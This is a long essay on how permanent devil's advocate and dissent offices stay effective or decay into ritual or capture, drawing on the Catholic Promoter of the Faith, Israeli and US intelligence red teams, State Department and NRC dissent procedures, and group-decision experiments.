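# What keeps a permanent devil's advocate office effective, and whether AI critics can be given the same safeguards

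## Which offices are compared, and which features may keep them working

A devil's advocate argues against a position to test it. Some institutions have made this a permanent job. The Catholic Church, which gave the role its name, kept an official to argue against each proposed saint. Israeli military intelligence has a department that disputes its own analysts' assessments, and several US agencies have procedures for employees to contest decisions. The usual reasoning is that people who work together for years come to share assumptions, and that subordinates tend to keep their objections to themselves. Leaders can set up such a body with little more than an order, but it is harder to keep it able to change decisions decades later.

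The results of formal dissent differ widely even within one government. *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 review of dissent procedures at six agencies by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes two US cases. In 2019 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees the nuclear industry, clarified its policies after an employee filed a formal dissent about reactor fuel. Managers at first rejected the dissent, but the employee appealed, and the agency's executive director for operations replied with thanks and a list of changes. In the other case, about five years after the invasion of Iraq, Joseph Cassidy, a diplomat with 20 years' service, used the State Department's Dissent Channel to challenge the US embassy's political strategy there. Cassidy remembers hearing that the National Security Council had discussed his message, but the strategy stayed the same and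 he recalls no formal reply. Long afterwards, policy planning staff told him informally that the memo had merit, though not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks".

The two agencies had different obligations. The NRC had to investigate the disagreement and decide it, so its procedure is what POGO calls a resolution mechanism. The State Department runs a reporting mechanism, which only ensures that leaders learn of the disagreement. The procedures may not explain the whole difference in outcome, though. A regulator can clarify its rules on fuel fairly easily, while the Iraq strategy had years of political commitment behind it, and a better procedure might not have changed it.

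### What a standing contrarian office is

A standing contrarian office is a permanent unit or post assigned to argue against its institution's prevailing view or pending decision. Its permanence means it is already in place before anyone knows which decision will go wrong. Because objecting is the critic's assigned duty, it takes no unusual courage, and colleagues have less reason to see it as disloyal. But when US intelligence managers considered creating such a post in 1974, some complained that everyone would know the advocate was playing a role, and that the role would push its holder towards ever more extreme positions.

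Several similar arrangements do some of the same work, including the red team, a group ordered to attack a plan or assessment from an adversary's or outsider's point of view. In *Red Team*, a 2016 Council on Foreign Relations conference call, the political scientist Micah Zenko divided this work into simulations before a scheduled event, attempts to break into a defended system, and alternative analysis, which questions an organization's own assumptions. An ad hoc red team does one such job and disbands. For example, a small company can hire one to attack its computer network for two weeks for about $10,000.

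Break-in tests can also demonstrate a weakness directly, which most contrarian offices can't do. When Department of Homeland Security staff tried to smuggle banned weapons and explosives through airport checkpoints, they succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. Such a result is hard to dispute, though Zenko adds that many companies dismiss such findings anyway. A unit that disputes a forecast of an enemy's intentions can't run a comparable test before the event. It has only its arguments, so its usefulness depends far more on how the institution receives them.

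A dissent channel is a formal procedure by which any eligible employee may send a disagreement to senior officials. The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), a chapter of the department's manual, opened the procedure to all employees with US citizenship and promised them high-level review and a response. Because nobody has a duty to use it, a channel carries only disagreements that some employee holds and will take a risk to raise. A contrarian office can challenge a judgment even when everyone in the building is comfortable with it.

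An inspector general looks for waste, fraud, abuse and breaches of law or regulation, and has full access to an agency's records. Michael Horowitz, then chairman of the council of federal inspectors general, said in 2018 that they "are not to settle policy disputes". POGO cites this remark to explain why officials who doubted the war in Afghanistan got little help from inspectors general. An inspector general could establish that someone had broken contracting rules in Iraq, but judging whether the political strategy there was sound would fall outside the job.

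A whistleblower is a person who discloses wrongdoing, sometimes to Congress or the press. US statutes protect many such disclosures, but they do not clearly protect an employee who objects to a policy only because they think it is unwise. The Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal employees' complaints of retaliation, told POGO that the law's application to dissent channels was untested.

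The State Department did not always separate policy dissent from whistleblowing. Early Dissent Channel messages included complaints about waste and fraud, according to *The State Department Dissent Channel*, by department historian Sara Berndt and Holly Holzer, who formerly oversaw the channel. The channel narrowed to foreign policy after the department gained an Office of Inspector General in 1986 and Congress passed whistleblower laws. The department's manual still lists the channel separately from whistleblower disclosures.

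### The bodies compared

The Promoter of the Faith had to document every possible argument against a candidate for beatification or canonization. Pope Sixtus V created the post, and the canonization reform of 1983 removed most of its adversarial role.

The Control Department, or Ipcha Mistabra, belongs to Aman, the Israeli military intelligence directorate, and challenges the work of Aman's Research Division. *Intelligence Supervision*, published by Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in January 2024, reviews a Hebrew history of the department by David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza. The three historians describe the department's founding idea as "to shock, upset, shake, and destabilize", though they also recommend dialogue with the analysts. The department has lasted five decades, and a recent head of Aman, Tamir Hayman, turned it into a civilian body. Its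 long survival did not ensure that its warnings were heeded before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, ordered the creation of the CIA Red Cell two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Red Cell writes papers meant to provoke thought rather than to give the agency's authoritative view. Zenko told the Council on Foreign Relations that the unit picks its own subjects and doesn't have to clear its papers with other analysts.

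The secretary of state's Policy Planning Staff runs the Dissent Channel. The staff has 30 to 60 working days to send a substantive reply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a Differing Professional Opinion process for objections to positions it has already adopted, and a non-concurrence process, added in 2006, for objections to positions still under staff review.

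Military red teams have no common charter. Some are permanent staff sections in a headquarters, and others assemble for a single exercise or plan.

| Body | Start | Failure behind it | Size or use | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoter of the Faith | Late 16th century | None in particular | A single post | Much weaker since 1983 |
| Control Department (Israel) | After the October 1973 war | Failure to foresee that war | Far smaller than the analytic staff it checks | Active, now civilian |
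| CIA Red Cell | September 2001 | The 11 September attacks | A small unit | Active in 2016, by Zenko's account |
| Dissent Channel (State Department) | Right to dissent February 1971; channel 8 April 1972 | The Vietnam War | Almost nine messages a year, 1972–2017 | Active, with less official support |
| Differing professional opinions (NRC) | 1980 | Three Mile Island meltdown, 1979 | About ten cases a year or fewer, both procedures together | Active, with much shorter deadlines since March 2026 |
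| Military red teams | No single date; US commands expanded their use after 2001 | No single event | From a few temporary members to a permanent section | Varies by service and command |

The pre-1983 Promoter of the Faith and the Control Department clearly fit the definition of a standing contrarian office. The Red Cell fits it loosely because, although it is permanent and independent, it chooses its subjects and may never examine the judgment that most needs a challenge. The State Department and NRC procedures are dissent channels, included because their written rules on replies, appeals and reprisals address problems that a contrarian office also faces.

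Foreign Service officers still use the Dissent Channel for serious disagreements. In March 2025 ten of them used it to send a cable opposing the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), for which they later received an award (The Foreign Service Journal, 2026). One recipient told the Journal that the secretary of state had publicly denied the cable's existence. New employees may also be less likely to hear of the channel, because orientation training no longer mentions it, according to a New York Times report relayed in AlterNet's *US diplomatic capacity is being 'decimated from within' as morale plummets*.

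The NRC now aims to review a differing professional opinion in 11 to 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). It used to allow 135 and often took longer. Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, argues that many of the disputes have little bearing on safety and that reviews will be as thorough as before. The agency had tried the faster process on only two cases, both non-concurrences, so it is too early to say whether he is right.

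### Disasters, leaders and design

Most of these bodies began after something went badly wrong. The same pattern appears at NASA, which is not in the table. POGO reports that the agency set up a safety reporting system after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and a broader dissent procedure after it lost Columbia in 2003. American intelligence also failed to foresee the October 1973 war, and William Colby, then director of central intelligence, asked for a permanent challenge procedure. His staff studied the idea for about a year, most of the managers they consulted disliked it, and no decision appears to have followed. In 2001, by contrast, the Red Cell was at work within days of the attacks that killed thousands of people in the United States.

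The will to listen was probably strongest at the start, when the harm from not listening was recent. But nobody measured that will, and how often an office was used is a poor substitute. Berndt and Holzer count five Dissent Channel messages in 1971 and 1972 together, against a record 33 in 1977. Founders can also have mixed motives. The State Department created its channel during a management reform and at a time of damaging leaks, partly to keep disagreement out of the newspapers. Its first instructions stressed that dissent should stay inside the department, at least initially.

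People who have studied these bodies tend to consider the leader's attitude more important than any rule. Zenko told the Council on Foreign Relations that the boss's support is the most important practice, because without it a red team lacks access and money and turns into a "check-the-box exercise". A 2013 study for the NRC, which POGO cites, likewise gave leadership commitment arguably the greatest weight. In INSS's account, Israeli insiders judge that the Control Department is more effective when the head of Aman places more trust in the department's head. That trust could also be a result of the department's effectiveness, since a chief may come to trust a critic whose work has proved useful.

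The argument for relying on the office's design, and not only on the leader's attitude, is that leaders leave. USAID opened its own dissent channel in 2011, and Donald Steinberg, the deputy administrator who had helped create it, left in 2013. A string of short-term appointees followed, and Steinberg told POGO that the channel had probably been lost in the shuffle. A good rule should preserve some of the founder's intention under a successor who does not share it.

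Eight features might do this, each directed at a different way of failing:

- Compulsory objection stops an institution from skipping the challenge when a case looks obvious or has powerful friends.
- A separate reporting line, meaning the official to whom a unit answers and may send its work without anyone else's approval, keeps the managers under criticism from softening or blocking it.
- Control of the agenda prevents leaders from steering the critic towards harmless questions, or towards their rivals' work.
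- Access to the underlying evidence denies the defenders of a view the easy answer that the critic does not know the facts.
- Staffing rules guard against an office full of people who share the house view, or who lack the skill to contest it.
- A duty to reply, usually in writing and by a deadline, makes it harder for a decision-maker to accept an objection politely and shelve it.
- Career protection keeps the fear of a bad rating or a lost posting from silencing the critic.
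- Publicity, even years later, makes it difficult for an institution to bury an objection or deny that anyone raised it.

Some of these features can conflict. A critic who reports only to top leadership and attacks in public may lose the cooperation of the analysts who hold the evidence. The Israeli authors saw a version of this in the Control Department, where a confrontational style strained relations with the Research Division and could exclude the critics from the discussions that shaped assessments.

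## Ritualization and capture defined

A contrarian office can fail in two ways that a count of its papers would not reveal. In a ritualized office, staff still write objections and officials still receive them, but the objections have no chance of changing a decision. A captured office may change many decisions, but it chooses its targets or arguments to serve someone's interests.

### A test for ritualization

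An office is ritualized for a given kind of decision if no objection within its reach would change what leaders would decide after hearing none. An objection is within reach if the staff could make it with the skill and evidence they have or could get in time. Changing a decision includes delaying it, adding a condition or, in intelligence work, lowering the stated confidence of a forecast.

The test covers objections the office could have raised, so the office's record of wins and losses can't settle whether it is ritualized. An office that loses every argument for ten years is not ritualized if the officials who reject its objections check its facts and can say what would have changed their minds. Its opponents may have had the better case each time, since a critic who must object to everything will often be wrong if the institution is usually right. It would be more worrying if officials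 treated strong and weak objections the same way.

An office may also raise few objections because proposers expect them and fix the weak points first. The test is whether an objection from the office would stop a careless proposal. If it would, the office still has power, which explains why proposers are usually careful. If it wouldn't, proposers are preparing for a threat that no longer exists, and the office counts as ritualized. That may seem harsh, since the office still does some good, but the good will probably last only until proposers discover that its objections can't stop them.

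According to INSS, the historians of Israel's Control Department judge it by its indirect effect, which is whether it makes analysts compete over the interpretation of evidence, and not by whether its own assessments come true. That standard is fair to a critic whose job is to argue the less likely case. But an office could claim to meet it without much proof, since nobody sees the draft an analyst would have written without the office.

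The hardest case is a critic who is right but unpersuasive. On 1 July 1965 George Ball, the under secretary of state, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memo titled "A Compromise Solution for South Vietnam". Ball began by writing that the South Vietnamese were losing and that nobody could promise victory however many hundred thousand troops the United States sent, according to an excerpt published by ADST, an archive of diplomats' oral histories. Johnson escalated the war, and Ball turned out to be right. His objections were a ritual, however sound, if no memo he could have written in 1965 would have changed Johnson's mind. If a better-documented memo would have done so, Ball lacked evidence or skill.

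Ball's recollections suggest that an objection's chance of changing policy may depend on when it is raised. In *Under Secretary George Ball*, an oral history interview, Ball (1971) said that the government could always have changed course. But he thought that domestic politics would have made it almost impossible for Johnson to withdraw just after taking office in 1963, and that each new commitment of troops made leaving harder.

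### A test for capture

An office is captured if its targets or arguments vary with the interests of those it should challenge, or of a patron. The test is whether an office would write the same paper about a proposal if the proposal's merits stayed the same and only who would gain or lose from the criticism changed. If the office goes easier on a plan because its author controls next year's budget, the people under challenge have captured it. A patron has captured the office if it goes harder on a plan because the plan's author is the patron's rival.

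A leader can tell the critic what to examine without capturing it, for example by pointing it to the decision that carries the most risk. Capture begins when the leader chooses what the critic examines to suit the leader's own convenience.

Ritualization and capture can occur separately. An honest critic may have no influence, and a captured critic may have a lot if it has a strong patron. Opponents of Team B, the outside panel that challenged US estimates of Soviet power in 1976, accused it of being captured and influential in this way. Finding an ignored critic a powerful patron can therefore give it influence but also lead to its capture.

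### How institutions tame a critic

James Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966. His *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) describes how officials who doubted the war lost influence without anyone silencing them, a process he called "the domestication of dissenters". It began when a doubter spoke up and colleagues gave him a recognized place instead of shutting him out. They encouraged Ball to become the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam. Thomson's own White House boss called him something like "my favorite dove", and he admits he enjoyed the acceptance. Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

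From then on, the others asked Ball to speak his piece at each round of escalation. He could feel that he had fought for what was right, they could feel that they had given the opposing view a full hearing, and the escalation went ahead. Thomson explained that the arrangement satisfied the dissenter's wish to stay in the group and everyone else's wish for a clear conscience. The objection thus became proof that the group had considered all views, which may have made the decision easier to take than if nobody had objected.

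The White House also had its doubters defend the policy, because it thought they could best soothe doubters outside government. One of Thomson's senior colleagues, who had dealt with Indochina since 1954, spent three quarters of his working days on letters, meetings with protesters and conciliatory passages for speeches. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title. By the test above, this was capture, because the administration chose the audience and the message.

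Thomson's evidence on Ball is weaker. He was guessing at what Ball felt, and he acknowledged that things might have gotten worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. If so, Ball's objections had some effect and were not entirely a ritual.

A critic can also soften without being asked to by superiors. Thomson called this the "effectiveness" trap. Officials prize their reputation for being effective, so they give way on today's issue to have influence on the next one, then face the same choice again. A permanent office is especially vulnerable because it needs the same colleagues' cooperation every month. The dialogue that the Control Department's historians favour is meant partly to keep analysts from taking criticism personally. A gentler tone does no harm by itself, but if the critic drops a strong argument or picks an easier target to keep the conversation pleasant, the analysts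 have begun to capture the office.

Ellerman (2025) also warns that once an official critic exists, other staff may decide that criticism is not their job and feel justified in keeping quiet. His article, *Devil's Advocacy Within Organisations*, is conceptual and reprints part of a dissenting paper from inside the World Bank. He still favours the role because it can gather objections from people who are too vulnerable to speak alone. He suggests rotating it so that no holder grows too comfortable or gains a reputation for disloyalty.

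### Experiments on assigned and authentic dissent

Listeners may also discount a critic because they know the critic is playing a part. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist, tested this in two experiments, which she describes in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In the earlier experiment, groups of four sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing among eight ranges that rose in steps of $75,000 from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Every participant favoured less than $150,000. The experimenters had scripted the messages that appeared to come from the other three members. Two of these fictitious colleagues agreed with the participant. The third, person B, either agreed too, argued sincerely for high compensation, or argued for it after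 the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B made the same arguments in both versions of dissent.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced sincere dissent produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced the devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting the position they already held, apparently because the assigned critic prompted them to rehearse their defence.

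*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) later tested whether a more believable advocate would do better. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, with an accomplice of the experimenters typing dissenting comments from a fixed script. In one condition the accomplice was a sincere dissenter. In the others she was a devil's advocate whose real opinion was unknown to the group, known to be the opposite of what she argued, or known to be the same. Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. Only sincere dissent raised the number and quality of the solutions. The advocate known to believe her own case did no better than the other advocates.

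That last result bears on Ball, who already thought in 1963 that the United States should leave Vietnam. His colleagues knew he meant it, but the label of devil's advocate may still have weakened him. Nemeth's explanation is that people don't engage with a role-player as they would with a real opponent. In an interview, Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she says that you can't argue with someone who is pretending.

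These experiments leave out much of what a contrarian office does. The scripts held the arguments constant, which isolated the effect of the role, but a real office is useful largely because it finds arguments and facts nobody else has presented. Nemeth also measured thoughts and proposed solutions, not whether a group abandoned a bad decision. And an institution can't choose sincere dissent when everyone in it agrees.

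Other experiments mostly support the preference for real disagreement. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) describes a study of 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Some groups agreed at the outset and others had a minority view, and some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from seeking only information that favoured their choice. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hiring problem that they could solve only by pooling what each member knew. Groups rarely solved it when all their members began with the same wrong preference, and they did better when members disagreed.

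An assigned critic may still add something when real disagreement is present. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey) studied groups deciding whether to keep putting money into a losing course, which was roughly Johnson's problem. Escalation fell in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro) compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must also offer a counter-plan. Across 25 groups, those with a devil's advocate worked from better assumptions but took longer to produce a plan.

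Sincere dissent has drawbacks too. Rice Business summarizes research that found strategic disagreement among senior managers went with poorer decisions and weaker company performance, partly because the two sides stopped listening to each other. Poor performance may also cause managers to disagree, but the finding makes it hard to recommend sincere dissent without limits. Psychologists have not settled how useful an assigned devil's advocate is, either. McIntyre, Hales and Moon (2026), in *Who Plays Devil's Advocate?*, start from the claim that devil's advocacy improves group decisions, but their four studies, with 1,481 participants, developed a measure of who tends to dissent and did not test that claim.

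### Multiple advocacy

If the problem is assigning dissent to one person, a leader could instead arrange a debate among several people who believe what they argue. The political scientist Alexander George proposed this in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972). In his system, the executive must make sure that advocates cover the range of serious options, compensate for differences in the resources they bring to the debate, and spot and correct breakdowns in the process before they distort the choice. George identified nine kinds of breakdown from US decisions about commitment, intervention and escalation.

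The resources matter because an advocate with a good case can lose to one with better connections. A note in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* lists access to the president, responsibility for carrying out the policy, and allies in Congress or the media as resources. Another note cites Thomson's account and similar doubts from George Reedy, Johnson's former press secretary, as reasons to be wary of relying on a devil's advocate.

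George wanted the president's national security adviser to act as custodian of the debate. The custodian should not also recommend policies, defend existing ones in public, protect the president's personal power or carry out decisions. These limits guard the custodian against capture, because each of those jobs would give the custodian a stake in who wins.

Multiple advocacy addresses the problem of role-playing, since most of the advocates are sincere and have their departments' support. It helps less when all the departments share an assumption. George would let the executive bring in outside advocates, but someone must first notice that a view is missing.

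Destler (1972), in *Multiple Advocacy*, objected that George had defined the custodian's role carefully but paid little attention to how its holder would get the leverage to play it. Destler also quoted John F. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen, who observed that presidents listen more to the person who must carry out a decision than to a mere "kibitzer". A standing critic, who carries out nothing, is at an even greater disadvantage. Mitchell points out that presidents choose advisory arrangements that suit how they think and handle conflict, and may not adapt to ones that don't. Three decades after his original proposal, George and Eric Stern concluded in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* that devil's advocacy helps somewhat against conformity, despite serious practical difficulties.

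### Must every permanent critic decay?

Taken together, these mechanisms support an argument that any permanent critic will eventually become useless:

1. The critic depends on the institution for money, staff, information and standing.
2. Effective objections impose costs, such as delay and embarrassment, on people who control those things.
3. Those people can cut the costs without closing the office. They can hear it out and proceed anyway, or favour a harmless version of it, as US intelligence managers did when they discussed a challenge post in 1974.
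4. Critics adapt. Those who want to keep their influence soften, and those who won't soften leave or lose access.
5. Listeners adapt too. Once they know that somebody has to object, they learn less from each objection and discount it.
6. Nothing reverses these changes, because the memory of the founding disaster fades and the office still appears active.

Given enough time, then, the office becomes captured, ritualized or both.

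The first two premises are hard to avoid, since a critic whose objections caused nobody any trouble would hardly be needed. The last premise is the weakest. The Control Department's historians divide its five decades into four periods that included both successes and failures, and link its changing position partly to how much importance successive heads of Aman gave it. Decline can evidently be reversed, so "must" is too strong. But if recovery depends on a sympathetic chief, the pressure towards decay remains under the next chief. Each design feature is meant to weaken one or more of the premises.

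| Design feature | Premise it attacks |
|---|---|
| Compulsory objection | Critics soften (4) |
| Separate reporting line | The critic is dependent (1) |
| Control of the agenda | Leaders cut the costs (3) |
| Access to evidence | Listeners discount objections (5) |
| Staffing rules | Critics soften (4); listeners discount objections (5) |
| Duty to reply | Leaders cut the costs (3) |
| Career protection | Critics soften (4) |
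| Publicity | Nothing reverses the decline (6) |

Access to evidence helps prevent discounting because people have to answer a new fact, whoever presents it. Staffing rules can bring in newcomers, who have fewer friendships to protect and may believe what they argue. Publicity lets outsiders notice when the office declines and push for changes.

Some of these remedies make another problem worse. A separate reporting line frees the critic from middle managers but makes it more dependent on one patron at the top. Requiring the critic to object makes people more likely to discount its objections, because they know it had no choice.

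## Objection as a compulsory step in the making of saints

The Catholic Church had a particular reason to order an official to argue against candidates for sainthood, since perhaps nobody else would. A candidate is dead and can't testify, and the Church considers only people whom many already believe to be holy, so most of those who come forward are admirers.

Admirers can be badly wrong about who deserves to be called a saint. In 1171 Pope Alexander III wrote to King Knut of Sweden about a monk whom some local people honoured as a martyr. He had drunkenly tried to stab two other monks after dinner, and they had clubbed him to death. Gray (2015) retells the episode in *The Evolution of the Promoter of the Faith in Causes of Beatification*, a legal history of how the Church learned to test such claims.

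Objection eventually became a compulsory step in making a saint. No case could lawfully be decided until the Promoter of the Faith had seen the evidence and set out his objections, and the candidate's side had answered them. The pope could still reject every objection.

### From a request to a duty

Before objection became compulsory, the case against a candidate for sainthood was heard only if somebody asked. In 1435 a bishop recommended Peter of Luxemburg for sainthood to the Council of Basel, an assembly of church leaders. Some members happened to have doubts and were willing to voice them, which slowed the case, and the council saw a need for further investigation. When the council discussed the case in 1436, the bishop of Digne asked to speak about a request from the "procurator of the faith" before it reached a conclusion. No law yet provided for an official of that name in canonizations.

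Gray dates the office later than the many accounts that credit Pope Sixtus V with creating it in the late 16th century. Pope Leo X had already used the title "promoter of the faith" in a letter of 1519. In 1588 Sixtus set up the Congregation of Rites, the Vatican department that handled canonizations, but his decree did not mention a promoter. For the next few decades the Church's public prosecutor, the *promotor fiscalis*, usually filled the role case by case.

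Having an official critic did not guarantee criticism. In 1610, when Pope Paul V was about to canonize Charles Borromeo, the prosecutor declared that he had nothing to say against the arguments in favour. He may have been right, but he did not have to show how hard he had looked for objections.

Pope Urban VIII closed this gap. A decree of 19 January 1630 required the promoter to put in writing any problems in the record of a case, and another in 1642 repeated this requirement. In January 1631 Urban appointed Antonio Cerri as the first permanent holder of the office, with the right to attend any meeting about any case, to supply the questions that witnesses answered under oath and to receive a copy of the evidence.

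The office's best-known holder was Prospero Lambertini, a lawyer who became deputy promoter in 1708 and held the main post from 1712 to 1728. The office began to separate from that of prosecutor with his appointment, because it seemed unfitting for the official who punished criminals to also examine saints. Lambertini wrote a treatise on canonization, first published in 1734. According to John Paul II's *Divinus Perfectionis Magister*, the 1983 law that replaced the old procedure, the treatise guided the Congregation for almost two centuries.

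Lambertini's years of objecting did not stop the cardinals from electing him pope, as Benedict XIV, in 1740. The next year he extended compulsory objection to marriage cases by creating the defender of the bond, an official who had to take part in every such case and argue that the marriage was valid. He had heard that some church judges declared marriages null too easily, and he was especially concerned about Poland, where some people had married three or four times while their former spouses were alive. He had good reason to think well of his old job, but he copied it knowing its faults better than most people did.

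### A case under the 1917 code

The Church's legal code of 1917 kept most of Urban VIII's procedure and described it in more detail. A candidate's supporters acted through a representative called the postulator, and later through an advocate as well. An ordinary case went through these steps:

1. The local bishop appointed judges, a notary and a local promoter. They collected the candidate's writings, heard witnesses about the candidate's reputation for holiness, and checked that nobody had started public worship of the candidate without permission. The promoter wrote the questions and called additional witnesses, including any who might speak against the candidate. The postulator could not attend the hearings.
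2. The record went to Rome, where the advocate summarized the evidence and argued for taking up the case. The Promoter General of the Faith, the senior promoter, wrote objections and the advocate wrote a reply. Cardinals gave their opinion, and the pope decided whether to proceed.
3. The pope ordered a second local investigation, this time into the details of the candidate's virtues or martyrdom. The Promoter General sent the questions under seal and named two sub-promoters to attend.
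4. The Promoter General and the advocate exchanged arguments about whether the investigation was legally valid. A small group of cardinals and officials ruled on this.
5. Three meetings then considered the merits. Officials and expert advisers attended the earliest, the Congregation's cardinals joined them for the next, and the pope presided over the last. The promoter could raise new objections before each meeting, and the advocate could answer them.
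6. After a similar exchange about miracles, the pope alone decided whether to beatify the candidate, which allows limited public veneration, and later whether to canonize.

The code enforced the promoter's role by voiding proceedings that lacked it. A local hearing was valid only if the promoter had received a summons or attended. In the second investigation, at least one sub-promoter had to be physically present. The local promoter could also stop the judges from closing the record if important evidence was missing. Supporters who wanted a quick result therefore had a strong reason to make sure their opponent attended.

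The promoter had no veto. The cardinals only advised, and the pope could approve a candidate over the promoter's objections or refuse one whose advocate had answered every objection. Requiring the promoter to object ensured that the pope had a written case against the candidate before deciding, but it could not make him take that case seriously.

### The argument for compulsion

A volunteer who attacks the reputation of a much-loved nun or missionary may look spiteful. The promoter was legally required to examine every candidate, so people could not reasonably ask why he had chosen to object to a particular one. The nickname "devil's advocate" suggests that some resented him anyway.

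Because objection is compulsory, someone must also argue against candidates whose cases seem obvious or who have powerful friends. Those are the cases where a critic is least likely to volunteer and a mistake is most likely to go unnoticed.

Gray also argues that separating the roles of advocate and judge helps the judges. Before the Church did this, the people examining a candidate had to think of the arguments on both sides and then choose between them. Someone who has begun to favour one answer may discount the evidence against it without noticing. If two other people make the arguments, the judge can concentrate on weighing them. But this benefit depends on a capable opponent. A weak promoter might reassure the judges more than having none, because they would believe they had heard the best case against the candidate.

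### When objections become a formula

The main argument against compulsion is that listeners discount a critic who must object, especially one who raises many trivial points. Some of the advice to promoters invited this problem. Noval, a canon lawyer who published a commentary on the code in the 1920s, recommended the example of earlier promoters who had raised difficulties "even if they are only slight", at least on the main questions. He argued that a difficulty that seems slight at first often turns out to be serious. That is a good reason to investigate small difficulties, but it is less clear that the cardinals needed to hear about all of them. The code itself asked for brief, clear objections.

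However, Noval wrote in his original Latin, which Gray prints, that a promoter fulfils the office best if he openly admits well-proven facts, or even praises them in moderation. Gray translates this as nearly the reverse, that such a promoter gives the office too little attention. The Latin version describes a better critic, because if a promoter sometimes concedes that the evidence for a virtue is strong, the cardinals can learn something when he does not concede. On this reading, the law required the promoter to search for difficulties and report them, but left him free to say how much they mattered.

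One part of the procedure did turn into a formula. At the end of a local investigation, the local promoter had to write privately to the Promoter General about the reliability of the witnesses and the conduct of the case, and he could add his own opinion of the candidate. Gray reports that promoters often used a standard text for these letters, stating that the investigators had taken the greatest care, kept every rule and heard witnesses who seemed trustworthy. The local promoter had sat through the hearings and might have known more about the case's weaknesses than anyone in Rome, but he usually confirmed only that everyone had followed the rules.

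That is close to ritualization, since a letter worded the same way for strong and weak cases can hardly change a decision. The Promoter General's objections were not necessarily as empty, because he had to write about a particular life, and an advocate who wanted to win had to answer him. Someone required to produce a document can fall back on a template, but that is harder when an opponent will reply point by point.

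### Delay, cost and quality

By the 1960s many people in the Church thought the procedure was so formal that it delayed cases unnecessarily. An ordinary case could involve six rounds of written objections and replies, and the record had to be copied by hand. Pope Pius XII suggested that typewriters might be allowed, in a message published in 1959, after his death.

The delay could damage the evidence. Detailed questioning took place in the second investigation, which often began long after the first, and by then some eyewitnesses had died. A procedure meant to be exceptionally thorough was therefore losing some of the best testimony. In 1878 the Congregation had advised bishops to collect detailed evidence the first time, but the 1917 code left this advice out.

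This delay came largely from investigating the same life twice, under two authorities, so most of it can't fairly be blamed on compulsory objection. The written exchanges took time too, but the Church could investigate once and still require the promoter to object to the results, as it did for some years.

The cost of objections is hard to separate from the cost of the rest of the process. A case needed a postulator and, in Rome, an advocate with advanced training in law and theology. Under rules from 1678, an advocate could handle no more than six cases at once. The process probably favoured candidates, such as members of religious orders, whose supporters had money and could wait. Each serious objection would have added to the cost, because somebody had to research the answer.

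Molinari's encyclopedia entry *Devil's Advocate*, later revised by the encyclopedia's editors, makes the strongest claim for the quality of the promoter's work. It says statistics clearly show that several promising cases had to be abandoned because nobody could satisfactorily answer the promoter's objections. Even in successful cases, it adds, the objections forced supporters to examine the candidate's life more deeply.

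If that is right, the office's objections could stop a case that had looked likely to succeed, so the office was not just a ritual. But the entry gives no figures and names none of the abandoned cases, so a reader can't check how strong those cases were. The records could also mislead, because supporters may stop when they run out of answers or when they run out of money, and in either case the last document in the file would be an unanswered objection.

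A long wait for sainthood does not by itself show that objections caused the delay. Lorenzo Giustiniani, the candidate in Leo X's letter of 1519, became a saint only in 1690. Objections may have contributed to the 171-year delay, but so may lost interest, lack of funds or a series of popes with other priorities.

A careful judge could turn down a weak case without a promoter's help. In 1088, centuries before the office existed, Pope Urban II told the bishop of Nantes that the evidence for an abbot's sainthood was insufficient and that miracles required eyewitnesses. The office was more useful as a safeguard against judges who were hurried, partial or impressed by the crowd.

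### What moved to the historians

The reforms began because a trial depends on witnesses, and some candidates had been dead for centuries. In 1930 Pope Pius XI dropped the second investigation for candidates whom no living witness had known. He also created a historical section in the Congregation, under a Relator General, to study the documents. The promoter could still object, and the historians had to answer objections that fell within their field. From 1939 a commission of three experts searched the archives for each of these older cases.

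Pope Paul VI extended the single investigation to recent candidates in March 1969. Rome stopped appointing sub-promoters to watch over local hearings, although the Promoter General continued to supply the questions. In May Paul split the Congregation in two and gave canonizations their own department. He kept the promoter's right to submit objections and said the new department would examine cases on the model of a trial. The Church had removed the duplicate investigation that caused much of the delay, but it still had an official opponent.

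John Paul II ended that arrangement on 25 January 1983. He explained in the law that bishops had often asked for a simpler but still sound process, and that the Congregation had to meet the needs of experts. The law created a group of relators, who study cases with the help of outside collaborators. The relator writes the "Position", the document everyone else relies on, following the rules of critical hagiography, the scholarly study of saints' lives.

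| Task | Under the 1917 code | Since 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the local investigation was lawful | Promoter objects; cardinals and officials rule | Undersecretary checks; a department meeting rules |
| Prepare the main case document | Candidate's advocate, with the promoter's objections included | Relator, with an outside collaborator |
| Assess historical documents | Experts appointed when needed | Historical advisers, for older cases and some recent ones |
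| Argue against the candidate | Promoter General | No assigned official |
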